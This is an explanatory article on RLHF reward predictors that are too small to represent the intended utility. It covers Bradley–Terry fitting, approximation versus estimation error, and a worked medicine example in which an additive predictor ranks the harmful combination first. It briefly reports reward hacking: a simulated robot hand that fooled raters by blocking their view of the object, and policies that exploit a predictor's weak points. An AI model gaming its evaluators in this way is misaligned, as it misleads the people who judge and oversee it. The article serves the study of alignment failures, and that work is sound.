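# Reward predictors too small for the intended goal: why more training data can leave an agent misaligned

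## How is an agent trained on a learned reward, and where can the reward go wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to favour actions that bring higher rewards. In chess, designers can write the reward in one line because the rules define a win. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so engineers ask people to judge examples, fit a second model to the judgements, and train the agent on that model's scores. The second model is called the reward predictor, or reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

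A reward formula is hard to write by hand because of the inputs it needs. If it takes the agent's observations, it can score only what is in view, and the designers must know beforehand how success will look through the agent's sensors. If it takes the agent's internal model of the world, the designers must know how the agent will represent things, and that representation changes as the agent learns. These difficulties don't prove that a learned reward is necessary, but they are a good reason to expect that agents with complicated goals in complicated environments will depend on one.

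The intended utility function is the scoring that designers or users want the agent to pursue. Nobody observes it directly. The predictor stands in for it during training, so the predictor's errors become part of what the agent pursues.

### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games. While an agent practised, the software picked pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The software refitted a neural network, the reward predictor, to all the answers so far, and the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. Training the agent, collecting comparisons and refitting the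 predictor happened at the same time, so new behaviour kept producing new comparisons.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward formula existed.

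A comparison yields no score by itself. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 under which the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference in scores. If the predictor gives outcome A the score r(A) and outcome B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of d. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

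Suppose the predictor scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the loss for one pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and fitting pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the pairs.

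Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. Comparisons therefore determine scores only relative to one another. Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero where people disagree, so a loss that stays above zero doesn't prove that the predictor is too small. If 80 in 100 people prefer A, for example, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.50, which occurs when A's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

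### Training the policy on the scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method, describes how developers adapt this plan to language models. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on written examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. To build the predictor, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small layer that returns a single number. Finally, the policy, which is the language model itself, writes responses, the predictor scores them, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise its scores.

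Left to maximize the score alone, the policy can drift far from ordinary text and exploit the predictor's weak points. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average predicted score − τ × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that change. The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(score/τ) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If the starting policy produced the two responses above, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, equally often, the trained policy produces the first 4.5 times as often as the second when τ = 1, and 20 times as often when τ = 0.5. The calculation is the same whether the gap of 1.5 reflects a real difference in quality or a mistake by the predictor.

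Several current methods change one stage of this plan. Direct preference optimization fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate predictor, though it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit score. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Some developers replace the human judges with a language model. For mathematics and programming, a checker that tests the answer can replace the learned reward, but Liu and colleagues regard such checkers as a complement to learned rewards because the checkers do not measure helpfulness, tone or safety.

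### What a predictor can represent

The capacity of a predictor is the range of functions it can represent. Three different things set it.

The most familiar measure of a reward predictor's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. A network with more parameters can usually draw finer distinctions.

Features are the information the score depends on. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the reward depended on the last four observations. A predictor built on that assumption cannot reward a player for something that happened a minute earlier, however many parameters it has. In a language model, the features are the internal representation of the prompt and response, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in its 70B version. Two responses that produce the same list get the same score.

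Functional form is the way the model combines its features. The simplest form is a weighted sum of the features. Whatever the weights, such a sum can't treat a feature as good in one context and bad in another unless the model also has a feature for the combination. Giving each outcome a single score also restricts the form. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

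A predictor is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the intended utility function. If some setting does, the intended function is realizable. The predictor's scores may still differ from the intended function in ways that don't change any predicted preference. With language models, for example, a predictor may add any constant to all the scores for one prompt. Liu and colleagues also use "misspecification" for the general gap between a fitted score and the true utility, whatever caused it. In the first, narrower sense, misspecification is a property of the model's design, so a developer could in principle establish it before collecting any data.

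Earlier work on learning from preferences often assumed that rewards were linear in hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks instead, which removed that restriction. Their robotics results are limited evidence of how complex a reward these networks can learn, because the true rewards in those tasks were simple, at most quadratic in the features. For a general assistant, there is no known formula for the intended utility function against which to check a learned reward.

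### Four sources of error

Too little capacity is one of four reasons a learned reward can be wrong. These reasons call for different remedies, and it is not immediately clear from an agent's bad behavior which reason applies.

When the predictor has too little capacity, even its best possible fit to unlimited data would still be wrong. This remaining error is called the approximation error. Fixing it requires a different predictor, with more parameters, other features or another form.

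Estimation error is a separate problem that arises when the right parameter setting exists, but the sample of comparisons is too small or too noisy to find it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) analyses this realizable case with linear rewards. Its bound on the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons cut the bound roughly in half.

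Neither remedy helps if the judgements do not reflect what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to them as grasping. A predictor could have matched their ratings perfectly and still have rewarded the wrong behaviour. More time does not always help raters either. In another experiment cited in the paper, people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Raters also differ in values and expertise, and a single score has to combine their answers.

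The last source of error is the change in the policy during training. The predictor learns from a sample of behaviour, usually that of an early policy, and the trained policy then produces outcomes that were rare or absent in that sample. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a predictor with a low average error on its own data can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that it achieves much less of the intended utility than the best policy would. The average gives little weight to outcomes that are rare in the sample, but the trained policy may produce mostly those outcomes.

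Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong, the table-tennis video game. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. When they collected comparisons throughout training, with the same kind of network, the agent did nearly as well as one trained on the real score. This is good evidence that the network had enough capacity to represent a reward that led to good play, but had lacked examples from the right stage of the game.

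### The three conditions for a correct reward

A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the method the centre of a research programme on agents that behave as their users intend, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their approach, the reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They wrote that a model can learn the correct reward function if it has unlimited data from the right distribution and enough capacity.

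The conditions match three of the four sources of error. Unlimited data removes the shortage of comparisons, the right distribution removes the gaps in coverage, and sufficient capacity removes the limit on what the predictor can represent. The claim assumes that the feedback expresses what users want. Leike and colleagues address that difficulty separately by proposing that trained agents help people with their evaluations. Most discussion of RLHF concerns judgements, data and coverage. Capacity receives less attention, but a predictor can be unable to represent what the comparisons express even when the judges are honest and competent and the comparisons are unlimited and drawn from every situation the agent will meet.

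Leike and colleagues mention a lookup table, with a separate entry for every possible case, as the extreme example of enough capacity. No computer could store such a table for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, allows about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Any predictor that fits in a computer must therefore use rules that cover many responses at once, and it can be exactly right only if the intended utility function follows rules that the predictor can express. Leike and colleagues also argue that if any acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function produces it, such as one that gives reward only while the agent's history remains acceptable. They leave open whether a given reward model has the capacity to represent that function.

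Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, lists model misspecification as a separate class of failure from ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization, in which the predictor generalizes incorrectly to new cases. Mathematical work on RLHF often assumes that the model is correctly specified. For example, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) includes realizability among its standard assumptions, meaning that some setting of the parameters makes the true reward exactly linear in the features. Latham and Moharrami start from a similar assumption but note that, even when the features come from a large neural network, fitting a linear layer on top does not ensure that the model can represent the true reward. If it cannot, any guarantee has to include the approximation error, which may remain however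 many preferences people supply.

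## What does a predictor learn when it cannot represent the intended function?

With more training data, a misspecified predictor's scores become more stable. They converge on those of the best-in-class predictor, which is the function closest to the truth on average among those the model can represent. This average weights each outcome by how often it occurs in the training data.

### The closest function in the class

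Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, selects the parameters θ that give the observed data the highest probability. Equivalently, it maximizes the average of log f(X | θ), where f(X | θ) is the model's probability for an observation X. The Bradley–Terry loss in the previous section is an example.

Suppose the data come from a distribution g that the model may not contain. A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), gives a short argument for where the fit ends up. As the sample grows, the average of log f(X | θ) approaches its expected value under g. That expected value equals a constant minus the KL divergence between g and the model, so the parameters with the highest likelihood approach

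θ* = the θ that minimizes E_g[log g(X) − log f(X | θ)].

The expectation on the right is the KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to keep a policy near its starting point. If the model contains g, the minimum is zero and the fit is exact. Otherwise the minimum is above zero, and the fit converges to the member of the model closest to g in KL divergence. The argument requires a unique minimum and some technical conditions, for which the notes cite Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (*Econometrica*, volume 50, issue 1, 1982).

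The formula becomes simpler when people give numerical ratings. If ratings scatter around the intended utility with normally distributed noise of a fixed size, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared difference between the true and predicted scores. Maximum likelihood is then the same as least squares, and the limit is

θ* = the θ that minimizes E_D[(u(x) − r_θ(x))²],

where u(x) is the intended utility of outcome x, r_θ(x) is the predictor's score, and D is the distribution of outcomes in the training data.

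*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) derives the matching result for comparisons by studying the implicit score in direct preference optimization. With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting this score minimizes the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, summed over all pairs of responses and weighted by how often people compared each pair. The same algebra holds for a separate reward predictor because its loss has the same form.

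Both formulas depend on the make-up of the data, through D in one and the comparison counts in the other. This hardly matters if the predictor can be exactly right, because zero error is then the minimum however the outcomes are weighted, as long as the data cover the outcomes in question. A misspecified predictor can reduce its error on one outcome only by increasing its error on another, and the frequency of each outcome determines which error adds more to the total error.

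Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. A straight line fitted to a curve is steeper when most of the data lie on the steep part of the curve than when they lie on the flat part. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore get different coefficients even if neither made a mistake. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the result to regression in general, showing that when a model's form doesn't match the true relationship, its best-fitting parameters depend on where the inputs fall.

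Bayesian methods have the same problem. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates them all with each observation. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in the limit the probability concentrates on a set of settings that depends on the model, the prior and the true source of the data. This set can contain several settings, and the probabilities within it need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider range of models that the probability concentrates near the settings with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If there is a single closest setting, the learner becomes nearly certain of it even though that setting is wrong. Low uncertainty about the parameters is therefore not evidence that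 the model can represent the truth.

### Two medicines

A small example shows how far the best-in-class predictor can be from a useful one. A patient can receive medicine A, medicine B, both or neither. Giving neither is worth 0 and either one alone is worth 1, but the two interact badly, so giving both is worth −1. The predictor is additive, with a constant k plus one weight for each medicine:

score = k + v·a + w·b,

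where a is 1 if the patient receives A and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for B. Engineers fit it by least squares to unlimited ratings that are correct on average. In the data, 33% of cases are "neither", 33% are "A alone", 33% are "B alone" and 1% are "both".

The data treat the medicines alike, so the best fit has v = w. The predictor's errors, meaning its score minus the intended utility, are then

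- neither: k
- either one alone: k + w − 1
- both: k + 2w + 1.

At the minimum, a small change in any parameter leaves the mean squared error unchanged. For the constant, this means that the errors average to zero over all the data:

0.33k + 0.66(k + w − 1) + 0.01(k + 2w + 1) = 0, or k + 0.68w = 0.65.

For a medicine's weight, it means that the errors average to zero over the patients who received that medicine:

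0.33(k + w − 1) + 0.01(k + 2w + 1) = 0, or 0.34k + 0.35w = 0.32.

The solution is k = 1/12 and w = 5/6. If all four cases are equally common, the same two conditions become k + w = 0.25 and 2k + 3w = 0, which give k = 0.75 and w = −0.5.

| Outcome | Intended utility | Fitted score when "both" is 1% of the data | Fitted score when all four cases are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
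| A alone | 1 | 0.917 | 0.25 |
| B alone | 1 | 0.917 | 0.25 |
| Both | −1 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

In the first fit, the score is off by 0.083 for 99% of the data. The error for "both" is 2.75, but that outcome is so rare that the mean squared error is only 0.0825. "Both" is the worst outcome but gets the highest score, so an agent that maximizes the score gives both medicines. The second fit has a mean squared error of 0.5625, almost seven times as large, but it gives the highest score to "neither", which is better for the patient than both medicines.

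In the first data set, each medicine adds about 1 among 99% of the patients, and an additive predictor has to apply the same gains to patients who take both. It could lower the score for "both" only by lowering the scores for single medicines or changing the constant, and either change would add error where nearly all the data are.

If "both" makes up a share p of the cases and the other three outcomes stay equally common, the fitted score for "both" is 3(1 − p)/(1 + 8p) − 1, and the mean squared error is 9p(1 − p)/(1 + 8p). As p approaches zero, so does the error, while the score for "both", the worst outcome, rises towards 2. The predictor ranks "both" first when p is below 10% and "neither" first when p is above 10%. At exactly 10%, all four outcomes score 0.5. No value of p makes it rank a single medicine first, because A and B have equal weights. If the weights are positive, taking both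 medicines scores higher than taking one, and if they are negative, taking neither does.

Comparisons lead to the same result as ratings. Suppose people compare pairs of cases drawn at random from the first data set, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true utilities. The additive predictor then gives each medicine a weight of about 0.83, almost the same as the 5/6 from least squares, and still ranks "both" highest. When all four cases are equally common, the weight is about −0.39, so "neither" ranks highest.

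Gopalan and colleagues construct a similar reversal with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Their policy has one parameter, and near its starting point it can represent only implicit rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, fitting them gives an α close to 1, which matches that pair but ranks the second response, the best one, last. The trained policy then earns a lower average reward than the untrained one. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second responses, α is negative and the best response ranks first. People judge by the same true rewards in both cases, and only the choice of pairs differs.

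### One missing term

The intended utility in the medicine example is a + b − 3ab, where the product ab equals 1 only when the patient receives both medicines. With one more parameter, a weight on ab, the predictor can match all four utilities exactly. Given unlimited data covering all four cases, it would then learn the right scores whether "both" made up 1% of the data or 25%. The original failure therefore comes from the predictor's form, since the ratings were correct and the data included the rare case.

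The missing term is harder to find when there are more inputs. With ten medicines, an additive predictor has 11 parameters, a predictor with every pairwise interaction has 56, and one with every possible interaction has 1,024. Designers who don't know which interactions matter must include many unnecessary terms or use a flexible model that can learn the relevant interactions.

The data may also not show that a term is missing. If no patient in the data had received both medicines, the additive predictor would match every rating and would give "both" a score of 2. More generally, Buja and colleagues explain that a model is more likely to appear correct over a narrow range of inputs, because a simple form approximates a complicated one better there.

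### A poor fit can still guide good choices

The additive class contains a predictor that gives the optimal choice, medicine A alone, the highest score. With a constant of 0, a weight of +1 on medicine A and a weight of −1 on medicine B, the scores are 0 for neither, 1 for A alone, −1 for B alone and 0 for both. Least squares does not select this predictor because its mean squared error on the first data set is 1.33, sixteen times that of the best fit. Other weights with the same signs fit better, but any additive predictor that ranks a single medicine first has a mean squared error of at least 0.20, more than twice the minimum.

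A predictor can therefore fail to represent the utility function and still guide good action. Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization*, make this precise for problems in which software predicts costs and then picks the option with the lowest predicted cost. In one example, three options actually cost 1, 2 and 2, and only two predictors are available. One predicts costs of 10, 1.1 and 1, and the other predicts 1, 3 and 100. The first is much closer to the truth in total distance, about 9 against 98, but it leads to the third option, which costs 2. The second leads to the first option, which costs only 1, despite an error of 98 on the third.

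They propose to measure misspecification by how much worse it is to act on the class's best predictor for that decision than on the true function. This gap is zero in their example and for the two medicines, although neither class contains the true function. Multiplying all of a predictor's scores by a positive number changes the usual distance from the truth but not this gap, which should stay the same because the ranking does.

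A predictor that is good enough for one decision may fail at the next. If the pharmacy runs out of medicine A, the predictor with weights +1 and −1 recommends giving nothing, even though B alone would be worth 1. The least-squares predictor from the first data set gets this choice right, as long as "both" is also unavailable. The correct utility function is more useful than any single recommendation it supports because it works for every set of options.

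*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on prediction for decision-making, illustrates the same conflict with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. Only the point where the two costs are equal matters for the choice. The line that best fits the costs puts this point at 4 on the scale of conditions, but the true point is near 1. A line that fits visibly worse puts it in the right place and leads to nearly optimal choices.

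A worse fit to the data can be preferable only when the predictor is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the intended function. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares three ways to turn data into a decision: fitting a model and then optimizing, choosing the model's parameters by the quality of the resulting decision, and choosing the decision that does best on the data without a model. In large samples, fitting first gives the smallest losses of the three if the model family contains the truth and the largest if it does not.

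A misspecified predictor sometimes does no harm. Suppose that giving both medicines were worth 1.5 instead of −1. The additive predictor would still be misspecified, and on the first data set it would score "both" at 1.96, but "both" would now be the right choice. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) identifies a general class of such cases, in which the true function is far from any that the model can represent, yet the resulting decision is almost unbiased. So it also matters whether the predictor's errors change the order of the outcomes that the agent can bring about.

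### Missing cross terms in a heating problem

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model with nearly the same defect as the additive predictor. In the paper's simulation, one agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow of an eight-zone building. A second agent, the follower, then runs the heating and cooling to suit its own reward, which the leader does not know. The leader estimates that reward from the follower's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and uses the estimate to predict how the follower will respond to a change in the building.

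The estimated reward has diagonal quadratic features, meaning it depends on the square of each zone's temperature deviation but not on cross terms, the products of two zones' deviations. Like the additive predictor, it cannot represent that a deviation in one zone matters more or less because of a deviation in another. In the basis-mismatch test, the researchers included cross terms in the follower's true reward.

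The missing terms did not measurably reduce the leader's return. It averaged between −128.40 and −129.45, where values closer to zero are better, compared with −129.59 when the features matched the true reward. In another test, the researchers fixed three features at wrong weights, the three that the follower's behaviour revealed least about, and the return was almost the same, at −129.94. Adding cross terms that the true reward did not need lowered the return only slightly, to −131.84 with two extra terms and −130.92 with five.

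A larger loss came from a test in which the estimated reward could still be exactly right. The researchers fixed the three most important temperature weights, about 80% of the total, at their true values and let the method update only the others. The return fell to −141.43. The restriction on updates caused this loss, so it is not evidence about the effect of the missing cross terms.

A comparison method with access to the true reward did worse than the misspecified model, with returns from −171.38 to −155.81. This does not show that an incorrect reward is better, because the comparison method's exact calculation produced extremely large gradients, the signals that direct each update, which steered the leader into a poor solution. The estimation method avoided this problem by discarding directions in which the data carried little information, and Kusaka and colleagues credit this smoothing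 for the method's stability under the mismatch.

The result shows that missing interactions don't always ruin behaviour, but its scope is narrow. The leader's own reward was known exactly, and the flawed model only helped predict another agent's response. In RLHF, the flawed model supplies the reward that the policy maximizes, so its errors affect behaviour more directly. The experiment also had at most five runs per condition, all in one simulated building.

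### A learner who sees only some of the features

Missing features can make good and bad behaviour look identical. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the teacher knows all of them. The learner observes only some of the features, or some combinations of them, and tries to match the teacher's average values for what it observes.

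The simplest example is a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only whether it is in the central cell. The best policy moves to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells. A policy that moves to the left end and alternates between the first two spends as much time in the centre, so the learner cannot tell this very bad policy from the best one. The teacher gets a better worst-case result by demonstrating a less rewarding policy that alternates between the central cell and its right-hand neighbour. The only other policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the centre and its left-hand neighbour, which is less harmful than alternating between the first two cells.

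Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. Let w be the vector of true reward weights, scaled to length 1. The teaching risk ρ is the largest value of w·z over all directions z of length at most 1 in which the features can change without any change in what the learner observes. It is 0 if nothing the learner misses affects the reward, and 1 if everything that affects the reward is invisible to the learner, as in the row of cells. When the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features that it observes,

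difference in true performance ≤ ρ × distance between the two policies' average features.

If the match is only approximate, the bound has a second term that grows with the mismatch.

In the two-medicine example, the true weights are 1 for A, 1 for B and −3 for their product, which the additive predictor lacks. The weight vector has length √11, so the teaching risk is 3/√11, or about 0.90. Suppose a teacher gives A to half the patients and B to the other half, for an average utility of 1. A learner that tracks only the share of patients on each medicine could give both medicines to half the patients and nothing to the rest. Half the patients would still receive each medicine, but the average utility would be −0.5. The two policies differ only in the share of patients who receive both medicines, which is 0 for the teacher and 0.5 for the learner. In the original units, the bound is therefore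 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which equals the difference in average utility. Adding the product to the learner's features would reduce the teaching risk to zero.

Another theorem in the paper shows that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. The theorem assumes that the average features available to the learner form a region with a smooth boundary, where any change in the direction of the reward weights moves the optimum. It does not apply to the additive predictor that chose medicine A correctly, because a choice among four treatments gives a region with corners, and a corner can remain optimal for a wide range of weights. An incomplete predictor is thus more likely to pick the best of a few distinct options than to find the exact best point on a continuous scale, such as a dose.

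The bound describes the worst case, and typical results can be much better. Haug and colleagues tested learners with randomly chosen views of a 20-by-20 grid where the reward depended on 100 features. Performance varied less from learner to learner as the teaching risk fell, as the theory predicts. Many learners still did well at fairly high teaching risk, especially when rewards in the distant future counted almost as much as immediate ones. In that setting, recognizing one distant good location was often enough, because a learner did not have to find the nearest one quickly.

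## Why does more data not remove the error, and when does it help?

A predictor's total error consists of estimation error, which comes from a limited sample, and approximation error, which comes from limited capacity. How much the predictor gains from more data depends on the relative size of the two.

### Splitting the error

Let L(r) be the average loss of a predictor r on unlimited data of the same kind as the training data. Write r_n for the predictor fitted to n examples, r* for the best-in-class predictor and u for the intended utility function. Then

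L(r_n) − L(u) = [L(r_n) − L(r*)] + [L(r*) − L(u)].

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. The sample size n appears only in the first, so more examples leave the second unchanged. Both brackets depend on the distribution of the data, because L is an average over it. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), a tutorial that uses this formula, also mentions the error that arises when training stops before reaching the best fit to the sample.

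Increasing capacity by adding functions to the class cannot raise the approximation error, because the old best predictor is still available. It usually raises the estimation error, however. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a poor one fits the sample well by luck.

This rise is only a tendency. The standard bounds on estimation error grow with the number of weights in a network. For some networks in use, the bounds are large enough to suggest that learning should fail, but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that they do not prove it does. When a network has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the sample equally well, and the outcome depends on which one training finds.

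### The learning curves of a small and a large predictor

A learning curve plots the error against the number of training examples. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) gives its basic shape for squared error: a constant for what the model cannot express, a constant for noise in the labels, and a term σ²/n that shrinks with the sample. In ordinary linear regression, σ² is roughly the number of parameters d times the variance s² of the ratings around their true values. Measured against the intended utility, so that the noise in the labels drops out, the error is then about

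floor + s²d/n,

where the floor is the approximation error.

Take ten medicines, of which only A and B interact, and suppose that patients receive the other eight independently of those two. A and B occur in the same proportions as in the first data set of the previous section. The additive predictor has 11 parameters and a floor of 0.0825, as it did with two medicines. A predictor with every pairwise interaction has 56 parameters and a floor of zero. If the ratings have a variance of 1, the formula gives these errors:

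| Number of ratings | Additive predictor | Predictor with pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.119 | 0.187 |
| 545 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | 0.0825 | 0 |

The small predictor's error starts lower than the large predictor's but soon levels off. It falls by only 0.01 between 1,000 and 10,000 ratings, and unlimited further ratings would reduce it by another 0.001. The large predictor's error matches the small one's at about 545 ratings and keeps falling. The error of a predictor with all 1,024 possible interactions would also approach zero with enough ratings, but it would need about 12,000 to do better than the small additive predictor.

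A developer who compared the first two predictors at 300 ratings would therefore choose the one that can never be right. A flat error curve does not prove that a predictor is too small, because noise in the ratings can also make the error level off above zero. The formula underestimates the error of the large predictor at the top of the table, because it ignores the chance that a small sample contains no patient who took both A and B.

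### The two medicines with a limited sample

We can give the predictor in the two-medicine example its missing weight, c, on the product ab. The correct value of c is −3. We assume that the ratings contain no noise and come from the first data set, in which "both" makes up 1% of the cases. The chance that n ratings include no case of "both" is 0.99ⁿ, which is 60% for 50 ratings and 5% for 300.

If "both" never appears, ab is zero in every training example, and any value of c fits the ratings perfectly. A common tie-breaker is the minimum-norm fit, which takes the solution with the smallest weights. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches the same solution if all the weights start at zero. In this solution c is 0, so the predictor is identical to an additive one fitted to the same sample, and the agent gives both medicines.

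A single rating of "both" sets c to −3 and corrects the choice. The larger predictor's mean squared error, averaged over possible samples, is therefore about 0.09 × 0.99ⁿ for n ratings, which is 0.054 for 50 ratings and 0.004 for 300. The additive predictor's error is at least 0.0825 for any sample. Noise makes little difference to the larger predictor. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, one rating of "both" would have to be about two standard deviations too high to rank "both" first, which has roughly a 2% chance of happening.

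An agent that has an interaction weight but no data on the rare case makes the same mistake as an agent that has unlimited data but no interaction weight. More ratings of the same kind can correct only the first agent. If the rare case makes up 1% of the data, 459 ratings bring the chance of missing it below 1%. If it makes up 0.1%, that takes about 4,600 ratings. If doctors never prescribe the combination, ordinary records will never include it, but the engineers could correct the first agent by requesting a single rating of it.

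The default value of c also matters. A cautious default, anywhere below −1, would make the larger predictor score "both" below a single medicine, so the agent would choose correctly even before the predictor had learned anything about the combination. The additive predictor has no c, so it can't be corrected this way.

Engineers can also use the training data to tell the two failures apart. The larger predictor fits every rating in its sample perfectly, but the sample doesn't include the rare case. The additive predictor still overrates that case after training on many examples of it, which engineers can see by examining the ratings of "both" separately.

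### What theory gains by assuming that the predictor can be right

The theory of learning from preferences usually assumes realizability, which means that the approximation error is zero. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this assumption often does not hold in practice.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, assume realizability for a set of candidate reward functions, and also that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. In return, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one from a number of comparisons that grows, apart from smaller factors, like

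d × R⁷ × log(number of candidates) / ε²,

where R is the range of the true reward. Any loss above zero is attainable with enough comparisons. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so going from a million candidates to a trillion merely doubles the requirement.

Earlier bounds grew exponentially with R because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large score differences. If two responses differ by 5 in score, people prefer the better one 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 6, 99.8% of the time. Telling these two cases apart takes a great many comparisons. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by repeatedly replacing the policy that supplies the second response with a better one, so that the two responses stay close in score. More comparisons and closer ones both reduce estimation error, but neither would help a predictor that cannot express the difference between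 the responses.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also assumes realizability and shows that an agent can follow its current estimate without special exploration. The agent's total regret over T rounds of feedback then grows like log T, whereas an earlier result for general preferences implied growth like √T. Ignoring constants, total regret after 10,000 rounds would be about 9 under the new result and 100 under the earlier one.

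*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the fastest rate, considering only whether the predictor ranks the best response first. Besides realizability, Kang assumes that the class is compact, a technical limit on its size, and that under every reward in it the best response beats the alternatives by some minimum margin. The expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Because of the margin, any predictor in the class that fails to pick the best response loses at least a fixed amount. Only the true reward reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited comparisons, so every predictor that picks wrongly has a loss higher by at least some fixed gap. The chance that this gap does not appear in a random sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

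The middle step of this argument fails for the additive predictor. On the first data set, its lowest-loss setting ranks "both" first, which is the wrong choice. The rest of the argument still applies, so the chance that a sample leads to any other choice shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. More data therefore makes the agent reliably choose "both", losing 2 per patient, as quickly as it would make an agent with a well-specified predictor reliably choose correctly.

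In Kang's simulation, which had six possible responses, the loss was close to zero well before round 100 of 200. The true reward was a product of five context features, a matrix of weights and five response features. The fitted reward had the same form, so the simulation does not test the assumption that the predictor can represent the true reward.

### What remains true without the assumption

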